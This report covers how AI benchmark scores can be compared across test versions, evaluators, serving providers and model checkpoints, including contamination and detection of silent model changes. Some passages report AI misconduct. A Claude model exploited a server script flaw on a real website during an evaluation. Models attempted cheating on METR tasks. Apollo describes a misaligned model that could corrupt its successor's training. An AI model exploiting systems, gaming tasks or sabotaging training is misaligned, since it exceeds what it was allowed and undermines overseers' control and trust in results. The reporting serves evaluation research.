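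By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not support reliable time-horizon estimates above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that models' abilities in AI research and development are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended. Horizons from that update are therefore based on a different set of tasks from the January figure of 5 hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

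### A retired test and a closed environment

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The model writes a code change, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the reasons.

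One reason was faulty tests. Engineers checked 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Often the hidden tests required details that the problem description didn't mention, such as the name of a function. If a model can't fairly solve any of the 82, the highest score it could fairly get is 83.6%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

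The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them it drew on knowledge of the project's later release notes. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID.

Deleting the 82 bad problems and recalculating old scores on the other 418 wouldn't have fixed the series, because the contamination would remain. OpenAI also checked only problems that o3 had trouble with, so the deletions would favour o3 over models that had trouble with other problems.

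OpenAI recommended a different test, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top-scoring model therefore failed only about 20% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, it must have passed some of the broken ones. Some hidden tests reject good solutions and others accept incomplete ones, so no simple correction would repair the scores.

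Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations in October 2026, after finding that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. During one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run the calculations there. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that Anthropic discontinued some public evaluations or moved them offline. The restrictions will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

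Losing web access changes the environment of a test that used the live web, so the test needs a new first digit in its version number, even if every question stays the same. The effect on scores is hard to predict, because a model loses pages it needs to answer honestly but also loses shortcuts like the one on the university's server. Pages on the live web also change daily, so a saved copy of the relevant pages would make later runs easier to compare with one another. If Anthropic restores access, the test still shouldn't go back to its old version number, since the company has also changed its web tools to detect and block unsafe actions.

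### Rerunning, keeping both series and linking

Running the old models on the new version gives the most reliable comparison, but it takes time and is sometimes impossible. METR makes six runs per task, or about 1,000 runs for each model, and the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. For TH1.1, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. METR ran two models, o1-preview and a version of GPT-4, on the new tasks in the old harness before their developer withdrew them. Other test makers could do the same whenever a developer announces that it will soon withdraw a model.

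Keeping both series takes little effort. METR's page offers the old version alongside TH1.1, so readers can still compare two models within the same version. But once the old series stops, new models have no score in it. METR also drew a combined trend that used the old estimates for the three earliest models and the new ones for the rest. Its doubling time was about 196 days, the same as before the revision, even though the trend since 2023 had steepened. A combined trend can hide a break like this, so it needs a label showing which version each point came from.

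Linking estimates how scores on one version correspond to scores on another, using models that took both. Suppose that three models score 40, 50 and 60 on version 1 of a test and 34, 46 and 58 on version 2. Each 10-point rise on version 1 goes with a 12-point rise on version 2, so the slope of the line is 1.2. To turn 40 into 34, the line also has to subtract 14:

v2 = 1.2 × v1 − 14

A fourth model has only a version 1 score of 55. The line converts this to 1.2 × 55 − 14 = 52 on version 2. The model's record should keep 55 as the measured score and label 52 as linked, giving the formula and the three models used to derive it.

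The linked score is less certain than a measured one. Suppose each version has 500 questions of its own. The score of 55 then has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, which multiplying by the slope raises to 5.2. Chance errors in the scores of the three linking models add about 4.6 points of uncertainty in the line. The combined margin is √(5.2² + 4.6²), or about 7 points, so the fourth model's version 2 score could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 59. If the model had taken version 2 directly, the margin would have been about 4.4 points.

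### When linking fails

METR's published estimates allow a small test of linking on real data. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the old and new estimates for the other six models in the table predicts a TH1.1 horizon of 163 minutes for GPT-5. METR's rerun gave 214 minutes, with a wide confidence interval of 117 to 480. The prediction falls within that interval but is 24% below the estimate.

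A link is least reliable outside the range of scores achieved by the models used to make it. In the worked example, a version 1 score of 10 would become −2 on version 2, and anything above 95 would become more than 100. Evaluators can avoid impossible values by fitting a curve that levels off at 0 and 100, but they would still be guessing about scores outside that range.

Linking also fails when the two versions measure different abilities. If version 2 replaces multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones, a model that is good at ruling out wrong options may lose more points than the others. Warning signs are models changing rank between versions or points lying far from the line. With only three models, there is little chance of spotting either sign, particularly if they are similar models from the same developer.

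Contamination can also distort the link. If the fourth model was trained on version 1 questions, its score of 55 is too high, and the formula multiplies the excess by 1.2. A link from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro would therefore tend to overstate the scores of whichever models had memorized the most of the older test. Each linking model must also be the same snapshot, with the same settings, in both runs. Otherwise the line reflects changes in the model as well as the test.

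### Testing the seven-point gap for chance

Assume now that the developer and the outside evaluator both used version 1.0.0. Together they recorded 645 correct answers out of 1,000, or 64.5%. If the two runs had the same underlying success rate and each used its own random sample of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be

√(0.645 × 0.355 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 0.030, or 3.0 percentage points.

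The gap is 2.3 standard errors wide. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in fifty, so it is reasonable but far from conclusive evidence that something else differed between the runs.

If both parties ran the same 500 questions, neither can have drawn an easier set, and they can use a sharper test. The evaluator can match the two per-item files and sort the questions by who got them right. The result might look like this:

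| | Evaluator's run correct | Evaluator's run wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's run correct | 295 | 45 |
| Developer's run wrong | 10 | 150 |

The runs agree on 445 questions, so only the other 55 show which run did better. If only chance separated the runs, these 55 would split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired results of this kind, divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum: (45 − 10)/√55 = 4.7. Chance alone would produce a split as lopsided as 45 to 10 about twice in a million tries. Pairing the results also reduces the margin of error on the 7-point gap from 5.9 points to 2.8.

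Pairing helps more when the two runs agree on more questions. If the runs had been statistically unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 230 questions, and the formula would give 35/√230 = 2.3, the same as the test on separate samples. The totals would still have been 340 and 305, so a reader needs the per-item files to count the actual disagreements.

The files also show where to look for the cause. If all 23 of the evaluator's refusals and cut-off answers were among the 45 questions that only the developer's run got right, removing them would leave a split of 22 to 10. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty. The evaluator should still rerun the test under the developer's settings, because choosing which questions to drop after seeing the answers makes it easy to explain away a difference.

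NAAIMES advises evaluators to check early that their results are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores, since a large discrepancy may mean that a provider is serving a degraded version of the model. It suggests using the exploratory questions for this, but it recommends only two to five of them, which is too few to distinguish a 61% model from a 68% one. The check can also bias the results, because an evaluator who looks for bugs only while the scores disagree will tend to end up with the developer's score.

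### What the mixed models in NIST AI 800-3 add

A score can be used to estimate a model's accuracy on the test's own questions or on all the similar questions its makers could have written. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because they also depend on which questions happened to be chosen for the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

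The 2.8-point margin of error in the paired test allows for chance in which questions were selected, so it suits a claim about similar questions in general. The margin would usually be smaller for a claim about these 500 questions alone, because it would only need to cover random variation between attempts at the same question.

The report's generalized linear mixed models estimate the abilities of the tested models and the difficulty of the questions together. In a simple version, the chance *p* that a model answers a question correctly follows

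log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

where *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. The method treats the difficulties as draws from a bell-shaped distribution. In the tests by Keller and colleagues, it gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to a simple average. Its extra precision comes from extra assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

NIST's summary of the report shows that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for language models. Test makers who replace a leaked question with one they consider equally hard may therefore shift the scores without realizing it. If version 2 keeps 400 old questions and adds 100 new ones, an evaluator could use the 400 to put both versions on one scale and then measure how hard the new questions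 are. This would link the versions better than a line through three total scores, but it still assumes that each question is about equally hard for every model of the same ability, which is false when some models have memorized questions.

The models also separate variation between questions from variation between attempts. The tested systems averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the logic task they were less consistent between attempts at the same question, while on the table task their performance varied more between questions. For a more precise comparison, an evaluator would do better to add attempts on the logic task and questions on the table task.

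### The comparability signal in *Evaluation Cards*

Readers rarely have per-item files from both parties, so EvalEval's site uses a simpler check, which Reuel and colleagues call the comparability signal. It applies wherever the database holds at least two scores for the same model, benchmark and metric. If the scores differ by more than 5%, the site flags the difference and lists the recorded settings that don't match. It has separate flags for differences between setups and between organisations. Researchers might see a warning that scores diverge by 0.07, with the temperature and the number of worked examples listed as the settings that differ. General readers see the warning as a caveat in plain language.

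The invented case would trigger the flag because its scores, 0.68 and 0.61, differ by 0.07. The same scores on a 50-question test would also trigger it, although chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time. Reuel and colleagues list the use of one threshold for every test as a limitation of the signal because it ignores sampling variance.

How well the rule works depends heavily on the number of questions. Suppose two organisations test the same model, which has a true success rate of 65%, on separate random samples of questions. If the threshold means five percentage points, they would get a false alarm about 40% of the time with 100 questions each, 9% of the time with 500, and 0.1% with 2,000. The rule also misses real differences on large tests. With 10,000 questions each, a 3-point gap is more than four standard errors but raises no flag.

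A fixed threshold works when nobody has reported the number of questions. When the number is reported, the site could require a score gap to be both larger than chance would explain and large enough to matter to a reader. The list of differing settings is useful in both cases, but it includes only recorded settings, and a listed setting may not have caused the gap.

### Identical settings or the best settings for each model

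Evaluators disagree about whether models should be given the same settings, even when their scores come from the same version of a test. NAAIMES recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but using the same prompts and inference settings only if that suits the aim of the evaluation. For example, an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do has to find conditions that suit that model.

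Testing every model with identical settings leaves fewer explanations for a difference in scores. No model benefits from extra work on its prompts, and the evaluator can't favour one developer through a series of small choices. But a shared setup can still put some models at a disadvantage. When METR moved its old tasks from Vivaria to Inspect, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse and the other three models did not, so a comparison of the five would depend partly on which harness they shared.

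Testing each model with the settings that work best for it prevents an unsuitable prompt or tool from lowering its score, which matters most when an evaluator needs to rule out a dangerous ability. It also makes the score depend on the evaluator's skill and budget. Developers know their own models well and can tune them for months, so a table that combines each developer's best result partly compares tuning effort.

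METR's practice is a workable compromise. Scaffolds, such as Claude Code or Codex, differ between models, but METR chooses them all by the same procedure, using a small development set of tasks, and then measures performance on a separate, larger set. An evaluator with a simple question-and-answer test could likewise give every model the same number of trial prompts and the same practice questions. If the budget allows, a second run with identical settings for every model would show how much of the ranking depends on the tuning.

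In the invented case, the outside evaluator was estimating how the model performs in typical use. If the developer was instead looking for the highest score its model could reach, a reader would need to know what a rival's evaluator was trying to measure before comparing either score with the rival's.

Government institutes have tried to settle some of these choices together. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced a list of agreed practices and open questions in February, after the network's members met in San Diego. AISI expects the fuller guidance that followed in July to make evaluations more comparable, and the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents. The two announcements and the guidance don't report scores from institutes that tested the same model, so they don't show how closely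 two institutes' results would agree. To find out, each institute could run the same model snapshot on the same questions, first in its own harness and then in a shared one. Any disagreement that disappeared in the second round would have come from the harnesses.

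## Identifying the model that was tested

Comparing two scores for a model assumes that the same model produced both, and a shared name is weak evidence of that. Reuel and colleagues note that one model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources. Their site maps these names to a single identifier. This helps readers find all the scores, but it can hide a real difference, because "0613" is the date of a snapshot, while "gpt-4" alone means whatever version the API served that day. A provenance record should keep the exact label the evaluator used, even if a database later lists the score under a different label.

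### What can differ under one name

The same model name can refer to different weights. TAIRC's newsletter essay *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims* notes that an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) may come in base, instruction-tuned, fine-tuned and merged variants, while a public claim gives only the family name. The company hosting a model can also replace its weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites a changelog showing that Together AI, a hosting company, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

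A provider can also change the precision of the weights, the number of bits used to store each one. Developers often release weights as 16-bit numbers. A provider can round them to 8 or 4 bits to save memory and money, but the rounding can change the model's answers.

A deployed system has other components besides the weights. One is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Separate safety filters may block a request or an answer, so a refusal that looks like the model's own may come from other software. Some products also route each request to one of several models or servers, and the routing can go wrong. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks before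 anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

The software used to serve a model can strongly affect its test results. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else constant. Its *Why benchmarking is hard* concludes that the provider is the biggest source of variation in results, especially for open models. Some providers returned empty answers or cut them off below the advertised length limit. Amazon's service did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting for OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels.

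Artificial Analysis found a similar spread across eleven hosts of gpt-oss-120B on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The software developer Simon Willison describes its chart in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (2025). Eight hosts had a median score of 93.3% over 32 runs, while Google's scored 83.3% and Amazon's 80.0%. Two of the eight had improved to 93.3% since an earlier version of the chart. The model was the same, so they had presumably fixed their software.

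The rule for sorting fields puts the weights, precision and routing in the provenance record, and the system prompt, filters and serving software in the result record. Outside evaluators should enter "unknown" for any of the six they can't see, which is often all of them.

### What each identifying field proves

An evaluator can identify the exact files of an open-weight model, but for a hosted model, most of the fields record what the provider said or what the evaluator requested.

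| Field | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Open weights** | | |
| Repository and revision code | Which published files the evaluator chose | Whether the software loaded those files |
| File hashes | That two sets of files are identical to the last bit | Who made the files |
| Precision and rounding method | Which version of the weights ran | Little, if the hashes cover the rounded files |
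| Tokenizer and chat template versions | How the software turned text into model input | Any later changes by the harness |
| **Hosted model** | | |
| Dated snapshot | Which fixed version the provider says it served | Whether it did |
| Endpoint | Which company's servers received the requests | Whether they passed them on to another company |
| Access dates | Which announced versions are possible | Unannounced changes |
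| Settings sent | What the evaluator requested | Whether the provider applied them |
| Fingerprint returned with each answer | Whether the provider's own label changed during the run | Changes that the label doesn't cover |

The revision needs to be a commit ID, which identifies one fixed state of the repository, because a branch name such as "main" points to new files after every update. A hash is the strongest field in the table, since anyone with the files can recompute it. However, repackaging the same weights in a different file format changes the hash without changing the model, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the models behave differently.

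Evaluators are usually too quick to assume that an endpoint applies the settings they request. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested 36 endpoints for two open models and found that six showed no sign of applying the requested temperature. An evaluator can run the same check by sending a few prompts at temperature zero and again at one, then comparing how much the answers vary.

In the invented case, the two provenance records might look like this:

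| Field | Developer's run (68%) | Evaluator's run (61%) |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Checkpoint saved on January 12, 2026 | Product name only; no dated snapshot offered |
| Relation to the released model | Two weeks older | Whatever the public API served |
| Endpoint | Internal server | Developer's public API |
| Run dates | January 20 | May 11–12 |
| Precision | 16-bit | Unknown |
| Fingerprint | None | Same code on all 500 answers |

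The table can't show whether the weights behind the public name changed between the model's release and May. The developer could settle that by publishing the update history for those weights. It could also run the January 12 checkpoint under the evaluator's settings, which would show how much of the gap comes from a difference in checkpoints.

### Cases in which the tested and released models differed

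When Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, a site that ranks models by having visitors vote between two answers. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was a customized model, optimized for human preference (both quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, in which the model consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in TechEdt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

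Meta had distinguished the entry from the released model by labeling it "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", but without specifying how the two differed. When the tested model differs from the release, a provenance record needs a field that describes the differences.

OpenAI's o3 is a messier case. In December 2024 the company announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose development OpenAI had funded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that Epoch AI, which runs the test, got about 10% when it tested the released model in April 2025. At least three things differed between the two tests. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that the higher figure came from aggressive use of computing power while the model was answering. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI later said the company had optimized the released model for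 cost and general usefulness, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, which adds that Epoch used an updated set of problems.

Nobody outside OpenAI could work out how much each factor contributed. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that Epoch didn't know what the higher scores meant, and listed extra computing power, tools, scaffolding and majority voting as possible explanations. He was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model. Neither score is now comparable with new ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports a June 2026 update that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set.

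The same model's results on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test from the makers of ARC-AGI-3, are much better documented. ARC Prize tested a version called o3-preview in December 2024, which scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with much more. In April it tested the released o3, which scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The medium run returned answers to only 93 of 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, so the missing answers don't explain the drop.

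ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences that OpenAI confirmed between the preview and the released o3. The released o3 was a different model, could process images, had less computing power per question and was tuned further for chat and products. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The list, which took OpenAI little effort to provide, doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the drop in scores, but it gives readers reason not to apply the December scores to the product.

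By 2026 some outside evaluators were naming the model versions they received. In its June post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. It gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours for "GPT-5.6 Sol", with cheating attempts marked as failures, but doesn't specify which version produced the estimate. The choice may not matter much for software tasks, which seldom trigger refusals, but it would matter a great deal for a test of dangerous requests. Every result should therefore link to one version, even when the evaluator had several.

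Published figures can also change while the model names stay the same. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. One score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was 87.8% in the first copy, 78% three hours later and 83% the next day. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.99% in the live post. A spokesperson said that OpenAI always verifies evaluations before publication and that adjustments between draft and final version are normal. Astra's two figures nearly match ARC Prize's results for maximum and high reasoning effort in the adapted harness, so a switch of settings could explain that change. The changes to Fable's score are harder to interpret without a dated record of which version OpenAI tested and how.

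Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some risks, because employees may use a model internally long before the public gets it. During that time, a misaligned model could, for example, try to corrupt its successor's training. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is now one of four organisations that OpenAI has agreed to admit. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the company's promise to give Apollo selected unreleased models and training checkpoints.

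Giving evaluators earlier access to a model makes problems easier to catch, but it also makes it harder to identify which model was tested. A finding about a checkpoint from the middle of training may not hold for the released model, and finding no problems in the released model doesn't show that the checkpoints employees used before it had none. The record should give the checkpoint's date and, once the final model exists, describe any further training that followed.

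### Detecting a change from the answers alone

Providers don't always announce changes to their models, so researchers have developed tests that need only a model's answers. In a well-known early attempt in 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large drops on some tasks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that this showed changed behaviour rather than lost ability. For example, the newer GPT-4 had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, and the study counted such code as failing to run. Newer methods mostly avoid this dispute by testing only whether the model is the same.

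The method of Chauvin and colleagues, called B3IT, exploits near-ties. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and at a temperature of zero it should always pick the highest. For some short inputs, two tokens are so close that rounding and other noise on the servers decide between them. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, after which the model gives the same token every time. The test has three steps:

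1. Send many random short inputs to the model three times each at temperature zero, and keep five that produce more than one answer.
2. Send each of the five another 50 times and record how often each token comes first.
3. At every later check, send each of the five three times, for a total of 15 requests, and compare the answers with the record.

The test statistic is the total variation distance, averaged over the five inputs:

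TV = ½ Σ |*p*(*t*) − *q*(*t*)|

where *p*(*t*) is the share of the recorded answers that begin with token *t*, *q*(*t*) is the share of the new ones, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose that two tokens came up equally often in the record. If the model hasn't changed, three new answers split two to one with probability ¾, which gives a distance of 1/6, and agree with probability ¼, which gives ½. If a change has broken the tie, they always agree. A single input would therefore raise a false alarm a quarter of the time. All five would reach ½ by chance only (¼)⁵ of the time, or about once in 1,000 checks.

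Real ties are less even than that. Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine open models that they had altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. It achieved an AUC of 0.9, meaning that a randomly chosen altered model got a larger distance than an unaltered one about 90% of the time. For models with one step of fine-tuning, the AUC was 0.87. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. At that cost, the next-best method that uses only answers reached an AUC of 0.61.

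The team then checked 53 commercial endpoints every day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One was Together AI's switch from Mistral to Ministral. The endpoints were cheap ones, so the rate may be lower for the leading developers' own APIs. The method can't identify what changed, since new hardware can trigger a detection as well as new weights. It didn't work on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was invisible.

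B3IT compares an endpoint with its own past. Checking that a provider serves the model it advertises is a different problem, particularly if it sends only some requests to a cheaper substitute. *API-TAIL* addresses this for open-weight models. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts, then runs the advertised model locally to measure how surprising it finds each answer. For an answer of *L* tokens, the score is

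*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here *s*ₜ is the surprisal of token *t* (minus the logarithm of its probability), *H*ₜ is the average surprisal under the model's predictions at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which shift all the scores together. The method therefore first finds the temperature that centres the 200 scores on zero, then counts the answers with *z* above 3. Answers from a substitute model tend to stay above 3 after this adjustment. The alarm threshold comes from running the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, and ranged from five to eight answers out of 200.

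On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The chance of catching a provider that substituted 10% of its answers depended heavily on the substitute. For the advertised model Qwen3.8-27B, the detection rates were:

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
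| Sibling model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller sibling, Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Another company's model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

The 0% detection rate is a serious weakness, since an older version of the same model is a natural substitute. Even when the share of substituted answers was raised to 25%, the rate reached only 7%. An alarm also doesn't prove fraud. One endpoint that openly added its own system prompt set off the alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Because the auditor needs the weights, outsiders can't use the method on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra.

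A dishonest provider may also try to recognise test prompts and send them to the real model, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like normal traffic. B3IT's random fragments would be easy to spot, which makes it better suited to detecting careless changes than deliberate ones. A provider could also switch models partway through a conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) studies this kind of substitution and warns that a reseller could hide it by switching later and keeping the real model's text in the history. This is a particular concern for tests of agents, which run for many steps.

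B3IT is the practical choice for the outside evaluator in the invented case. Checks before and after the May run would show whether the model had changed during it, and saving the five inputs and their answers would let anyone repeat the check in June. The evaluator can't use it to compare the model with January's, because nobody recorded reference answers then.

### When a result expires

A result is out of date when it no longer describes the product people use. Staufer and colleagues ask evaluators to publish obsolescence criteria, the conditions under which readers should no longer rely on the findings. Their examples are substantial fine-tuning and changes in system components or deployment context. They also ask evaluators to state whether they will repeat the test and, if so, when or under what conditions. TAIRC's longer list includes new snapshots, prompts, tools, retrieval data and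 user groups. TAIRC would also re-examine the evidence after a serious incident, even if the configuration seemed unchanged.

"Substantial" is the weak word in the first list. A developer has an interest in calling its own updates minor, and an outsider usually can't see how much fine-tuning took place. Running the full test after every change is not realistic either, since METR's process takes at least one to two weeks per model. It makes more sense to match the response to the type of change:

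| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New weights, including fine-tuning | Full new run |
| New routing between models | Full new run through the product |
| Different precision, serving software or hardware | Rerun a sample; run the full test if the scores differ |
| New system prompt, filter or tool | Rerun the tests it could affect, such as refusal tests after a filter change |
| New users or uses | Check whether the test is still relevant; no rerun if it is |
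| Unexplained alarm from a detection method | Ask the provider and rerun a sample |

The last row calls for only a sample because B3IT can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which may have no practical effect on a score. But the sample has to be fairly large to be informative. If two runs disagree on a share *d* of *n* questions, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 1.96 × √(*d*/*n*). The two runs in the invented case disagreed on 11%, so rerunning 100 questions would give a margin of 6.5 points, enough to detect a badly configured server but not a modest decline. A margin of 3 points would take about 470 questions, nearly the whole test.

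Evaluators should choose these triggers before publishing, when they don't yet know which updates will raise or lower the score. For a hosted model without a dated snapshot, the only safe default is to assume that the result applies only to the days of the run. The evaluator's 61% is the score of the model the API served on May 11 and 12, and anyone relying on it in December needs evidence that the API still serves the same model.

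## Recording training data and model ancestry

The provenance record has to identify the exact checkpoint behind a score and also cover the data and parent models that went into that checkpoint. If the developer trained the model on the test questions, part of the score reflects memorization, and neither a hash nor a snapshot date would reveal that.

### Facts about training that change what a score means

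Overlap between the training data and the test is the most obvious problem, and it was one of OpenAI's reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified. Training on similar tasks is harder to judge. NAAIMES warns that practice on a test's format, as well as its contents, can raise a score above what the model would get on unseen material. ISED points out that developers can also use a published test to generate new practice questions. A search of the training data might then find none of the original questions, even though the developer had in effect trained the model for the test.

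The data cutoff, the date of the newest training material, offers some protection against memorisation, because a model can't have memorised a question written after that date. But a new question may closely resemble older ones. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) cites a finding that similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the contest. Fine-tuning may use newer data than earlier training stages, so each stage needs its own cutoff date.

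A fine-tuned model can inherit its parent's exposure to a test. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from another company. Earlier research that Anand cites found that when the parent was given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. A record that covered only DeepSeek's own training data would leave this out.

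Test answers can also reach a model through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A teacher model that had memorised the answers could pass them to the student this way, even if the student's developer had never handled the test.

### Tracing a fault through the lineage graph

These relationships form a graph. Its points are datasets, processing steps and checkpoints, and its arrows run from each input to whatever came out of it. In the invented case, the graph might contain these items:

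| Item | Made from |
|---|---|
| Forum archive | Scraped web pages |
| Cleaned corpus | Forum archive and a web crawl, after a step that removes duplicates |
| Base checkpoint | Cleaned corpus |
| January 12 checkpoint | Base checkpoint, fine-tuned on instructions |
| Released checkpoint | January 12 checkpoint, after two more weeks of training |
| Worked solutions | Text written by the January 12 checkpoint |
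| Small model | Another company's open model, fine-tuned on the worked solutions |

Suppose someone discovers in June that the forum archive contains 100 of the 500 test questions. Software can start from the archive, follow every arrow forward and mark each item it reaches, which here means all six other items. It can then list the results that are linked to the marked checkpoints and used the 500-question test. The list includes the developer's 68% and any score for the small model. It also includes the outside evaluator's 61%, marked "possibly affected" because nobody outside the company knows which weights the API served in May.

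A mark means a score needs checking. If the cleaning step removed the 100 questions, the trace should stop at the cleaned corpus, so each processing step needs its own entry with the code version and date. If a step is at fault, such as a filter that misses questions in an unusual layout, the same search finds everything downstream of it. Even if the questions did reach the model, their effect can fade with further training or resurface after fine-tuning, according to research Anand cites.

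### The developer's score without the leaked questions

If the cleaning step missed the leaked questions, the developer's file of individual answers might show that its model got 92 of those 100 questions right and 248 of the other 400. The score on clean questions would then be 62%, with a 95% interval from about 57% to 67%.

That is one point from the evaluator's 61%, but it doesn't show that contamination explains the gap, because the evaluator's score still includes the leaked questions. If the evaluator's run also got 92 of them right, it got only 213 of the other 400, or 53%, and the gap on clean questions is almost nine points. The two clean scores match only if the evaluator's run got 57 of the leaked questions right, which could happen if the later training had weakened the model's memory of them.

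The 62% may also overcorrect for the leak. The model did 30 points better on the leaked questions, with a margin of error of about 7, so chance does not explain the gap. The leaked questions may be easier, since standard exercises are more likely than obscure ones to circulate on forums. Running models that never saw any of the 500 questions would test this. If they average 80% on the leaked questions and 60% on the rest, 20 of the 30 points come from difficulty. Without memorized answers, the developer's model would then have got about 82 of the 100 leaked questions right, for a total of 330 out of 500, or 66%. If the reference models do equally well on both sets, the estimate stays at 62%. In either case, a rival's score is comparable with the 62% only if it covers the same 400 questions.

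The count of 100 itself depends on what the searcher treats as a match. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) takes every 50-character string that starts at a new word in a question and calculates the share that appears somewhere in the training data:

η = (strings found at least once) / (all strings in the question)

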